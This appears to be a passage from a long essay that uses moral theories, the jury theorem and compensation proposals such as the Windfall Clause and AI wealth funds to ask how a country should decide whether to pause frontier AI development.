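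*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the dispute a standoff. It finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but points out that adding up welfare is only one of many ways to combine people's interests, any of which might be the right one. Harsanyi's earlier paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, describes the economist Bergson's proposal that each person choose the formula for social welfare according to their own values. Voters who did that could each be impartial and still vote on opposite sides.

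Priority doesn't have to be absolute. Prioritarianism, also called the priority view, only gives extra weight to benefits for badly off people, so a large enough benefit to someone else can still outweigh a small one to the worst-off. If a benefit to one of the ten counts w times as much as the same benefit to anyone else, the pause is better when

60 × 1 + 10 × 2 × w > 30 × 3, which is to say when w > 1.5.

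Two people who both believe in priority will therefore disagree about the pause if one sets w at 1.4 and the other at 1.6. (The philosopher McCarthy thinks the view fails, on both ethical and conceptual grounds.)

Neither has an obvious way to prove the other wrong. Parfit discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to a city, where a disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where his healthy brother would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's welfare at 20 and the disabled child's at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. Nagel thought that the disabled child's smaller benefit was more urgent, though other considerations could outweigh it. According to Parfit, people who value both equality and total welfare have no principled way to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and can only say that a particular choice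 seems right. There is probably no principled way to choose w either.

Giving priority to the worse off is different from valuing equality, though the two often support the same policy. A pause that harmed the thirty and helped nobody would bring the thirty closer to the ten. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must count this as an improvement in one respect. Parfit considered this a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The priority view avoids the objection because, on that view, a pause that benefits nobody is not an improvement in any respect.

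### The strongest complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doesn't add up welfare across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person can object to a principle only because of what it would do to someone in their position, so many people with small complaints can't combine them into a large one. In his best-known example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching.

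Under a simple version of this idea, the best option is the one whose largest individual complaint is smallest. If the pause happens, each of the thirty can complain of losing 3. If it doesn't, each of the ten can complain of missing a gain of 2. Each of the thirty has the stronger complaint, so continuing is the better option. It would still be better if only one person lost 3 from the pause and the other ninety-nine gained.

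Scanlon's full theory gives a less definite answer, because it allows the strength of a complaint to depend partly on how badly off the person is. If complaints from the ten count for more than 1.5 times as much as other people's, their loss of 2 becomes the stronger complaint and the theory favors slowing. This threshold is the same as the priority view's only because of the numbers in this example. So this standard may also depend on a weight that nobody has settled.

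### Interests as members of the public

Brian Barry defined the public interest as the interests that people have in common as members of the public. A factory owner may profit from a rule that lets her pollute a river, but she also drinks the water, so she shares an interest in keeping it clean with everyone else in the town.

Barry's standard can't yet be applied to the example. It requires separating the effect on everyone as a member of the public from the effect on each group in particular, but the table gives only each person's overall gain or loss, and the same figures could arise in two ways.

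| What the pause does to everybody | The 60 | The 30 | The 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes life safer, +1 each | 1 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 + 1 = +2 |
| Delays cheaper services, −1 each | −1 + 2 = +1 | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 + 3 = +2 |

The public interest favours slowing in the first row and continuing in the second. Every other standard gives the same result for both rows, because each person ends up equally well off in both. Barry's standard helps find an interest that people share, but it doesn't make that interest more important than their other interests. In the first row, the thirty share an interest in safety but would still be better off without the pause.

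It can also be unclear whether a measure concerns the public at all. In a 1989 debate about Rousseau with Estlund and others, Grofman and Feld observed that a rule can look general but apply to hardly anyone, as some parts of the US tax code did. A limit on training models above a certain size could be such a rule if only one company was about to exceed it.

Some economists have doubted that a public interest exists. They cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that, when there are three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of conditions that all seem reasonable. Grofman and Feld thought this was a problem for voting procedures, and that a common good could exist even if votes reflected it imperfectly. Estlund replied that the proof also applies to the common good itself, if the common good depends only on how the options rank by each person's interests.

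Arrow's proof doesn't explain the disagreement over the pause, because there are only two options. The total welfare and priority standards also depend on the sizes of people's gains and losses, which rankings leave out. People who apply these standards have all the information about interests they could want, but disagree about how to use it.

### When the standards agree

The disagreement disappears if the thirty lose less. The next table keeps everybody else's gains the same.

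| Loss to each of the 30 | Change in total welfare | Complaint against slowing / against continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | 3 / 2 | Standards divide |
| 2.5 | +5 | 2.5 / 2 | Only the strongest complaint favours continuing |
| 1.5 | +35 | 1.5 / 2 | All favour slowing |

Slowing becomes the better choice by the total when the loss falls below about 2.7, and by the strongest complaint when it falls below 2. It was already the better choice by the majority and by priority to the worst-off. Barry's standard also favours slowing if the pause is good for people as members of the public.

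The standards agree because the people who gain from the pause now come out ahead on every one of them. More people gain than lose, total gains exceed total losses, and the largest individual gain is bigger than the largest individual loss and goes to somebody who is badly off. Most of the standards could also agree on continuing. If the ten each lost 2 units from the pause instead of gaining, and the thirty still lost 3 each, the total would fall by 50, the worst-off would be worse off, and the strongest complaint would be against slowing. Only majority rule would favour the pause, by 60 to 40.

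Harsanyi had the impression that his theory and Rawls's would recommend much the same thing in most situations. If he was right, people may often be able to judge a policy correct without deciding which theory is correct. Slowing AI could be a harder case than most because it might help or harm the worst-off. A call-centre worker with no savings might need more time to find other work, while a patient in a country with few doctors might need AI as soon as possible. Giving priority to the worst-off could favour either policy, depending on which of them is worse off and whether a national vote should count the interests of both.

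People's interests can conflict even when all the standards agree. At a loss of 1.5, thirty people are still worse off with the pause. They can vote against it without misjudging their own lives, though they can't defend that vote by any of these standards.

### Avoiding human extinction

Avoiding human extinction is the strongest candidate for a shared interest. Everybody who wants to go on living, including the thirty, has a reason to reduce the risk. But other interests can outweigh that reason. People who want to live still drive to work, and most would accept a slightly higher chance of dying to avoid some large loss.

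Suppose that each person would lose 1,000 units by dying, as in the earlier shareholder example, and that a pause lowers the risk of extinction. Each reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is then worth 1 unit to every person. The table adds this benefit to the original example, in which the thirty lose 3 units.

| Fall in the risk | Added gain for each person | Change in total welfare | Complaint against slowing / against continuing | People who still lose |
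|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −10 | 3 / 2 | 30 |
| 0.02 points | 0.2 | +10 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 30 |
| 0.1 points | 1 | +90 | 2 / 3 | 30 |
| 0.4 points | 4 | +390 | 0 / 6 | 0 |

The total favours the pause if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01 points, and all the standards in the first comparison favour it if the reduction is more than 0.05 points. But the thirty gain from the pause only if the reduction is more than 0.3 points, six times the 0.05-point threshold.

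Between 0.05 and 0.3 points, the pause is better on balance but worse for one group. Above 0.3, it is better for every group, and therefore for every person, since the members of each group are identical here. In a real country, a pause could be better for the average member of every profession and still harm many individuals. The jury theorem's shared-interest assumption holds only above 0.3, unless some people put the common good ahead of their own. Everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction in all of these cases, so that shared interest doesn't by itself show that everyone has an interest in the pause.

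People also differ in how much they would give up for the same reduction in risk. If the thirty were old and would lose 200 units instead of 1,000 by dying, the risk would have to fall by 1.5 points before they gained. A grandfather who cared a great deal about humanity surviving him might make the same sacrifice for a much smaller reduction.

Harsanyi measures how much things matter to people by observing the risks they will take. A person who will pay $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 values the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Somebody who would accept at most a 0.3% chance of death to avoid a loss of 3 units values their life at 1,000 units. Few voters have faced a choice like that about extinction, so the figure for any real person would be very uncertain.

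Some people think extinction is so bad that any reduction in its probability justifies any sacrifice. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, is a poor defense of this view because it works badly for choices under risk. In Harsanyi's example, a person in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job or fly to Chicago to take an excellent one. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so under maximin she should stay, however unlikely a crash is, and for the same reason she should never cross a street.

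Applied to AI, maximin would require any pause that completely removed the risk of extinction, even if the risk was one in a billion and the pause left everybody poor. But if a pause cut the risk from 2% to 1%, extinction would still be the worst outcome of both options, so maximin would rank them equally. Rawls proposed maximin for choosing the basic principles of a society, not for everyday choices of this kind, and Harsanyi disputed even that use more than any other part of Rawls's theory.

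People who agree that there should be a pause can also disagree about how long it should last. Suppose the first year lowers the risk by 0.5 points and the second by another 0.2, while each year has the same effects on work and pay as before.

| | Each of the 60 | Each of the 30 | Each of the 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | +6 | +2 | +7 | +490 |
| Second year | +3 | −1 | +4 | +190 |
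| Both years | +9 | +1 | +11 | +680 |

Everyone is better off with a one-year or two-year pause than with none, but the thirty are better off with one year than with two. A referendum on "two years or nothing" would therefore include an option that is best for every voter, but a referendum on "two years or one" would not. The danger of extinction can give people a shared interest in one vote on slowing AI even if their interests conflict in another.

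### What the jury theorem can still decide

All these standards require the same forecasts. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare and someone who cares most about the worst-off both need to know who will lose work, how much pay will change and how much a pause will reduce the risk. They can combine their forecasts even if they never agree on a standard.

The forecast of risk may be especially useful because it could also settle the policy. In the example, if a year's pause lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.3 points, everyone is better off with the pause and no one needs to choose between standards. If it lowers the risk by 0.1 points, the standards still agree. People have to decide which standard is right only if the reduction is below 0.05 points.

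Asking voters about each relevant fact separately might also help. Suppose people agree that a pause is correct if and only if it would make AI much safer and rival countries would join it. Suppose also that both conditions hold, and that each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right about each one, independently of the other. If people vote only on whether to pause, a voter says yes when she believes both conditions hold, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. About 64% vote against the pause, and in a large electorate the wrong result is almost certain. If people vote on each condition separately, about 60% are right on each, so the majority is right on both and the correct policy follows.

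The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second method the premise-based procedure and the first the conclusion-based procedure. Which one finds the truth more often depends mostly on whether people are better at judging the separate facts or the conclusion itself. The premise-based procedure also requires people to agree beforehand that these two facts are the ones that matter, and they might not agree on that for AI. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could want a third question, about what happens to the ten.

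Voters may not answer questions of fact honestly if the answers decide the policy. Suppose one of the thirty thinks a pause would lower the risk by 0.4 points but would also make him lose his house. He may be tempted to vote that a pause would do nothing for safety.

The theorem can also apply to the policy itself once people have agreed on a standard. If a country had agreed to judge technology policy by total welfare, continuing would be the correct choice in the original example, and each of the 100 people could be right or wrong about that.

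Without such an agreement, even voters who put their own interests aside may be answering different questions. Suppose 55% of them ask which option has the higher total and 45% ask which is better for the worst-off, and everyone applies their own standard correctly 80% of the time. Continuing then gets

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53%

of the vote. If the two groups swapped sizes, slowing would get 53%, though nothing about the pause or anyone's evidence had changed. This is Miller's problem again, with two moral standards in place of two sets of interests. A larger electorate would show more reliably which standard was more popular, and no more than that.

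### Whether competence needs an agreed standard

One could argue that a standard nobody has agreed on can't define voters' competence. If everyone in the original example votes for their own interest, 70% vote for slowing. Competence is then 0.7 if the standard is priority to the worst-off and 0.3 if it is total welfare. In a much larger country with the same proportions, the theorem would imply that the majority was almost certainly right by the first standard and almost certainly wrong by the second. A theorist who calls the voters "incompetent" for failing to maximise total welfare is judging them by a standard they never accepted. And since the choice of standard decides the answer in this example, whoever chooses the standard has chosen the policy before anyone votes.

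The natural reply is that people can be wrong by a standard they don't accept. Majorities in many societies have approved of slavery, and they were wrong even though they hadn't agreed to condemn it. The jury theorem requires only that the correct option not depend on the vote. If total welfare is what matters, continuing was correct before anybody voted, and a voter who chose slowing made a mistake even if she didn't know Harsanyi's argument.

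This reply seems right about what correctness is, but it doesn't make the theorem usable. The theorem supports a majority only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who is unsure which standard is correct can't tell whether competence in the example is 0.7 or 0.3, so they have no reason to expect the larger side to be right. The problem is worse because whole societies can be wrong about the standard together, as the case of slavery shows. People can therefore reasonably believe that there is a correct answer about slowing AI but have no way to use the theorem to find it.

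If a country tried to avoid this difficulty by voting on the standard first, and people already knew how the pause would affect them, the vote would in effect be about the pause. The 70 of the 100 who want the pause would gain from choosing priority to the worst-off, which leads to it, and the other 30 would gain from choosing total welfare. People would be more likely to judge the standard itself if they voted years earlier, before anyone knew which group they would belong to.

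## Whether compensation can align interests

People who can't agree on a moral standard for weighing their interests may still be able to agree on a payment. If those who gain from a policy pay the losers enough to make them better off too, everybody has reason to vote for it, which would satisfy the jury theorem's assumption that voters share an interest.

### Turning a conflict into a shared interest

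In the earlier example of 100 people, a twelve-month pause helped 70 and harmed 30, but the total losses were larger than the total gains. Suppose each unit of gain or loss is worth $1,000 to everyone. The table shows how each person fares if AI continues, compared with the pause, and what happens if the 30 share their gains from continuing.

| Group | Effect of continuing on each | Payment | Result for each |
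|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people who wanted more time to adapt | −$1,000 | Receives $1,050 | +$50 |
| 30 people whose pay AI raises | +$3,000 | Pays $2,800 | +$200 |
| The 10 worst-off | −$2,000 | Receives $2,100 | +$100 |

The thirty pay the other seventy a total of $84,000. This gives all 100 people a reason to vote for continuing, which would otherwise lose by 70 votes to 30.

The method works for any number of possible paces. Let T be the total gain at a given pace and gᵢ the part of it that goes to group i before any payment. Suppose the groups agree that each will end up with a fixed share of the total, sᵢ. Group i must then receive

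payment = sᵢT − gᵢ,

or pay that amount if it is negative. The shares add up to 1 and the gains add up to T, so the payments add up to zero and the groups need no outside money. Each group ends up with sᵢT, which is largest at the pace where T is largest. People may still disagree about which pace that is, but at least one side is then mistaken, so the jury theorem can apply.

Payment can support a pause as well. If the pause also cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the thirty would lose $2,000 each, or $60,000 in total, and the other seventy would gain $150,000. The seventy could cover the thirty's losses and keep $90,000.

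### The difference between could pay and did pay

A policy passes the compensation test, also called the Kaldor-Hicks test, if the winners could pay the losers enough to leave nobody worse off. Continuing passes in the example because gains of $90,000 exceed losses of $80,000. It passes even if the thirty winners keep all their money. The other seventy people would then be worse off and have no reason to vote for it.

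Compensation matters most if AI makes a country much richer but most of its people poorer. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) mentions economists' scenarios in which output doubles but wages collapse. In that case, the winners could easily afford to compensate the losers, so the conflict would be about whether they did.

The result of the test also depends on how much money people have. Suppose an investor values avoiding a pause at $20,000. A translator with few savings could pay at most $10,000 to get a pause, but would want $30,000 to give up one already in force. If there is no pause, she can't pay the investor enough to accept one, and if there is one, he can't pay her enough to give it up. The test therefore favors whichever policy the country already has. In other cases, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed, a change passes the test and then so does reversing it.

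Even a real payment may leave many people out. The thirty need only 21 more votes to win a referendum, so they could offer $1,100 each to 21 of the sixty and give the others nothing. They would win by 51 to 49 and spend $23,100 instead of $84,000, and 49 people would still be worse off.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The rate rises with a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The middle column shows the profit bands in dollars if gross world product were $120 trillion.

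| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe 1% of its profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to about $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

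Such a promise is cheap to make early. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that much and discounted future payments at roughly 10% a year, the expected cost would be about $650 million, compared with the roughly $414 million in cash that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to people whom AI harms. The money could pay for retraining in any country, which O'Keefe and colleagues see as a main advantage over most taxes. They leave open who would distribute it. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but the clause needs only the companies' agreement rather than the political majority a tax requires.

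The clause doesn't work well as compensation, because what a company owes depends on its own profits rather than on anyone's losses. If several companies compete to sell cheap translation, translators could lose their work while each company earns too little to owe much. Most of the gains would go to customers, who haven't promised to share them. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that the people whose writing and art the models learned from also have a claim on the profits. They would have that claim even if nobody lost a job to AI.

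### Public wealth funds

Most of the newest proposals would give the public part ownership of the AI industry. A public wealth fund holds shares on behalf of a country's people and can pay them some of the returns. US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one in June 2026 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). OpenAI suggested another in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly offered a more definite plan (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake*). In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine*, by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), argues for a National AI Dividend Fund, and Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* sets out how such a fund could work.

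| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Large AI companies, through a one-time 50% tax in shares | Everyone in America | More than $200 million in annual sales |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Every citizen | Returns on the fund's investments |
| Altman's plan | Leading US developers, each giving a 5% stake | The US government, for the public | A deal with the government |
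| Anthropic's options for severe job losses | Probably AI companies or investors, through taxes | The public | Unprecedented unemployment |
| Britain's National AI Dividend Fund | Companies that profit from public data, investment or infrastructure | The public, for example through savings accounts for young people | Commercial success that public assets helped create |

The $200 million threshold comes from Fortune (2026). OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual tax on highly valued companies, paid in shares worth 2.5% of the company's value. In the policy paper accompanying Amodei's June essay, Anthropic lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing as possibilities, and says it is less certain about the right answers here.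 Fortune reports that Amodei's essay suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Goran, the translator who can't retrain, loses $15,000 a year to AI, so the dividend would cover about 7% of his loss. A plumber who lost nothing would get the same cheque. If the $350 billion went only to 20 million displaced workers, each would get $17,500, enough to cover Goran's loss. But officials would then have to decide who had lost work because of AI.

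Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) casts doubt on whether the bill is practical. The bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics as well as companies that sell models. A company that issued new shares, even to pay its staff, would have to give the government half of those shares.

Altman's plan is much smaller. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the 5% stakes at about $800 billion, which is about $2,350 per American, once. They object that the fund would eventually run out, and want a permanent one like Norway's. (They also think that even Sanders's plan would raise too little, but they are judging it by the government's overall need for money, which is a harder test than compensating people who lose from AI.)

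A fund of this kind would align people's interests with AI companies' profits, but the pace that maximises profits may not produce the largest total gain. Share prices may barely reflect a risk that the companies impose on everyone else. If a pause reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, each American would lose about $100 a year, which may be a small amount to pay for safety. But a family that got most of its income from the dividend could have a strong reason to oppose a pause that was good for the country.

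Governments could face the same temptation. Sanders wants a public commission to use the fund's voting shares to block harmful decisions, and says people must be able to slow AI down. But the shares would probably lose value if the commission used them to slow AI. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration has already acquired these stakes without congressional approval. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a US think tank, told the outlet that a referee with a personal stake in the teams creates "a whole host of problems".

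### Promises made before the gains arrive

All these plans ask people to accept AI now in return for money later. The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that people who can bargain freely, and enforce what they agree, will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the advantage. If this were true of politics, a country would always choose the pace of AI development with the largest total gain and divide the proceeds.

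Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* argues that political bargaining does not generally lead to the best policy for society, even when the winners could compensate the losers. Powerful groups often choose policies that benefit themselves at society's expense. They can't credibly promise to share the gains of a better policy later, because no outside body could force them to keep the promise.

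Suppose the thirty promise to compensate the others once AI has raised their own pay, and the others think the thirty will keep this promise with probability q. The others need an expected payment of $80,000 to be no worse off, and the thirty have at most $90,000 to give. A promise can therefore satisfy everyone only if q is at least 80/90, or about 89%. If the others trust the promise less than that, the conflict remains, even though the policy passes the compensation test.

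Workers have particular reason to distrust promises about AI. A company that depends on its translators has to listen when they threaten to stop work, but not once AI does the translating. A contract offers some protection because courts can enforce it, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find loopholes in the Windfall Clause or break it. A government's promise may be even weaker, because the next government can repeal it. Progress criticizes Britain for squandering its North Sea oil money on tax cuts, while Norway put its own into a fund.

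Paying people sooner would reduce the problem. A tax on the use of AI, like the one Lehr and Restrepo studied, raises money as soon as firms adopt the technology. Shares in a public fund are also harder to revoke than a pledge, and voting rights give people some power to defend those shares. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which people reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if this required shifting political power between them.

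People who lose from a pause have a similar problem. If the government promises that it will last only twelve months, they have to trust the government not to extend it.

### What happened after the China shock

The United States has tried to compensate people for an economic change that was supposed to benefit the country as a whole. The federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offers retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs because of imports. Rising imports from China severely tested the programme. *The China Syndrome*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, reports that the share of US spending that went to Chinese goods rose from 0.6% in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell from 12.6% to 8.4%, though imports from China were not the only cause.

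Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme meant for these workers, did very little to make up for their losses. In an early version of the study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that it provided only about 1% of the increase in government support caused by Chinese imports. The rest came from unemployment, disability, medical and other benefits. The total increase fell far short of the drop in household income in the areas most exposed to Chinese competition.

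Wages in these places also stayed low and unemployment stayed high for at least a decade, according to *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016). Autor and colleagues (2021) found that average real income appears to have fallen in many areas, even on generous estimates of people's savings from cheaper goods.

Some dispute that the country lost jobs overall. AEI, a US think tank, cites a 2019 paper by Feenstra, Ma and Xu, who found that jobs created by US exports fully offset those lost to imports. If they are right, the failure to compensate is harder to excuse, because a new export job in one state does not help a furniture worker who lost hers in another, and a country that gained overall could have afforded to pay her.

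Compensation can also be expensive. The early version of the study estimated that, in the medium run, the efficiency losses from people's greater use of public benefits were about as large as US consumers' gains from trade with China. In the example of 100 people, the thirty have $90,000 and need to deliver $80,000. If more than about 11% of the $90,000 goes on administration, or on the costs of people working less, the thirty can't leave everyone better off.

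Anthropic has suggested a similar programme for AI called Automation Adjustment Assistance, according to a summary by Eastgate Software. The programme might reach even fewer of the people who lose out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms reduced young people's employment mostly by hiring fewer of them, and graduates who were never hired can't show that they lost a job.

### Losses that money can't repair

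Money can replace a translator's lost wages but can't help a patient who dies during a pause. With realistic death rates, 80-year-old Judith would lose about 120 years of expected life from a four-year delay in superintelligence. At $250,000 per year of life, the value economists typically use for Americans, her loss comes to $30 million. Sanders's entire $7 trillion fund could pay that amount to about 233,000 people, which is fewer than die worldwide in two days.

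Those figures depend on Bostrom's assumption that success would let people live for 1,400 years. But a patient who would have gained only ten years from a new drug would still be owed $2.5 million, and if she died waiting, only her heirs could collect it. The government could pay her in advance for accepting the risk, much as some employers pay extra for dangerous work. But she might not have long to spend the money, and perhaps nobody would know which patients a future drug would have saved.

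If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company therefore can't compensate people for a risk of extinction by promising to share its profits afterwards. It can only pay them beforehand, and those who think the risk is high may refuse any sum it could afford.

Future people might gladly pay the living to wait for a safer system, but they can't make the offer. A government could borrow money to compensate people who lose from a pause, leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt without having been asked. The living can also leave money to future people in a permanent fund. But suppose Kofi will be born only if there is a pause, and Lena only if there isn't. Neither arrangement would settle the conflict between them, because money paid to one can't compensate the other for never existing.

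Money may also fail to make up for some of what people lose with their jobs. A translator may value her skill, her colleagues' respect and the feeling that people need her, and a cheque could replace her salary without replacing any of these. If each of the ten worst-off needed another $1,000 to make up for such losses, the $10,000 surplus in the example would disappear. If no amount would be enough for one person, payments could not make the policy better for everyone.

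It would be hard to tell whether somebody who refused compensation was sincere or holding out for more. A government might reasonably go ahead even if a few people said no sum was enough, but it couldn't then claim that everyone shared an interest in the policy.

### Payments across borders

Each of the five plans in the table would pay people in only one country, although AI companies have customers all over the world. If Sanders's $350 billion were shared among 8 billion people, each would get about $44 a year. That would buy more in a poor country than in the United States, but it would still be far less than the wages a call-centre worker would lose with her job.

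Countries without leading AI companies have begun looking for their own share of AI wealth. The Malaysian government is studying a national AI wealth fund, though it hasn't decided how to finance it or who would qualify, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. Malaysia already attaches conditions to foreign AI investment. Google's $15 billion investment there includes 600 million ringgit for water infrastructure, around 1% of the total. A country can ask for such things if companies want its land, power or customers, but many of the poorest countries have little that companies want.

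Payments between rivals could also make a slowdown possible. In the game between the leader and the follower, at a 5% risk of catastrophe, the leader gained 2.4 units from a joint slowdown and the follower lost 1.8. If the leader paid the follower 2 units once both had slowed down, both would be better off than in a race. But the leader would then have 7 units and the follower 3, and either could get 8.5 by racing alone, so the payment could work only with reliable inspections. Amodei's plan, by contrast, is to preserve the US lead and restrict China's access to chips.

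### Which conflicts payment could remove

Payment is most likely to work for losses of income among living people in the same country. A tax on AI could take money every year from an editor who earns more because of AI and give it to Goran, who earns less. Neither would have to trust a promise about the distant future. If the tax left each of them with a fixed share of their total income, they would want the same pace of automation. Experience with Chinese imports suggests that a government would have to spend far more than it did then, and also pay people who never got a job.

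Payment could also align the interests of rival companies or countries if they could monitor each other, and it could give poor countries a reason to accept a pace of AI development that would otherwise harm them. But few existing proposals would send poor countries money. The Windfall Clause would raise less than $11 billion a year from a company until its profits passed $1.2 trillion.

Payment couldn't settle the disagreement between Hana and Judith about when to launch superintelligence, because Judith wants more years of life and Hana can't give her any. It also couldn't settle the conflict between possible future people, or satisfy someone who wouldn't accept a risk of extinction for any sum. Even if a country compensated everyone who lost income, people voting on AI's pace would still disagree about these questions, which are a large part of the case for and against slowing frontier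 AI.

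## Whether people vote for themselves or for the common good

A shareholder who would lose money from a pause in AI might still vote for it because she thinks it is best for the country. If everybody voted this way, and agreed on what "best for the country" meant, the jury theorem could apply even to a policy that harmed some of them. But some people probably vote for the common good and others for themselves, and the mixture can produce a result that neither motive would produce alone.

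### The mixed-motivation problem

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described this danger in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). To apply his example to AI, suppose slowing AI is in the interest of 40 out of 100 voters, and all 40 vote for it for that reason. The other 60 would be better off if AI continued, but they ignore this and vote for whatever they think is best for everybody. A fifth of them, or 12 people, think slowing is best, so slowing wins by 52 votes to 48.

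This result leaves most people worse off, and most may also think it is bad for the country. If the 40 would have split the same way as the 60 when judging the common good, 80 of the 100 voters think continuing is better for everyone. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024), Wolff concludes that we can't rely on democratic decisions to reveal "either the majority interest or the common good". His key assumption is that people who try to vote morally can make mistakes. If slowing really is worse for everyone and all of the 60 had recognised this, slowing would have lost by 60 to 40.

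The table shows what happens to the same 100 people when their motives change.

| How people vote | Votes for slowing |
|---|---|
| Everybody votes for their own interest | 40 |
| Everybody votes for the common good | 20 |
| The 40 vote for themselves, the 60 for the common good | 52 |
| The 40 vote for the common good, the 60 for themselves | 8 |
| Half of each group votes for themselves, half for the common good | 30 |

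Slowing wins in the third row because the people who gain from it are much more likely to vote for themselves than the people who lose from it. At least 38 of the 40 people who gain have to vote for themselves for slowing to win. If equal shares of both groups do so, slowing always gets between 20 and 40 votes and loses, so a mixture of motives isn't enough to cause the problem.

The problem arises more easily when opinion about the common good is more evenly divided. If 40 of 100 voters would gain from slowing, and 40% of both this group and the other 60 think slowing is best for everyone, slowing wins once 17 of the 40 vote for themselves, provided that the 60 still vote for the common good. The problem can also favour speed, if investors vote for their portfolios while everybody else votes for what they think is best for the country.

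Many voters may try to judge the common good but lean towards their own interest without noticing. In the 1989 exchange about Rousseau, Estlund and colleagues discuss the possibility that small biases like this cancel out in a large electorate, as long as people don't form factions. Suppose each person would have a 0.6 chance of recognising the common good if they had nothing at stake, and self-interest raises or lowers that chance by 0.2. If the correct policy helps half the voters and harms the other half, the first half have a 0.8 chance of recognising it and the second half have a 0.4 chance. The average is still 0.6, so the majority in a large electorate will almost certainly be right.

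But if the correct policy harms 80 out of 100 people a little and saves the other 20 from something much worse, average competence is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48,

and a large majority will almost certainly be wrong. A pause that protected a few occupations at a small cost to everyone else could fail in this way, even if all the voters sincerely believed they were voting for the common good.

### Why self-interest might count for little

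One vote almost never decides an election. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) points out that a vote is therefore very unlikely to affect the voter's own interests, whereas a shopper usually gets what she chooses. This is the main idea of the "expressive" account of voting, which Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed in 1993. According to this account, people mostly vote to express what they support, because they have so little to gain from voting strategically for their own benefit.

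Suppose a pause would cost an investor $20,000, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding a referendum on it. Voting against the pause is then worth a fifth of a cent to her, so she gives up almost nothing by voting for it if she thinks it is right. If she also believes the pause would be worth $100 to each of 300 million other people, the expected value of her vote to them is $3,000 in total. So even someone who cares only slightly about strangers has more reason to vote in their interest than in her own.

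This makes common-good voting more plausible than it might seem, but a person who loses nothing by voting against her own interest also loses nothing by voting carelessly. She might vote to show loyalty to a party or dislike of a technology billionaire, without judging whether a pause would help the country.

### What studies of voters have found

Political scientists have often found that self-interest has little effect on political opinions. In 1980, David Sears and three colleagues used a US survey from the 1976 election to study opinions on unemployment, health insurance, crime and the busing of children to racially mixed schools. People's personal circumstances had almost no effect on their opinions, while their party, ideology and racial attitudes had large effects. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found in 1981 that American voters judged governments more by the state of the national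 economy than by their own finances.

These studies don't prove that people vote for the common good. Racial prejudice is neither self-interest in the ordinary sense nor concern for everyone. Party loyalty can also hide some self-interest, since a person may have joined the party years ago because it served people like them.

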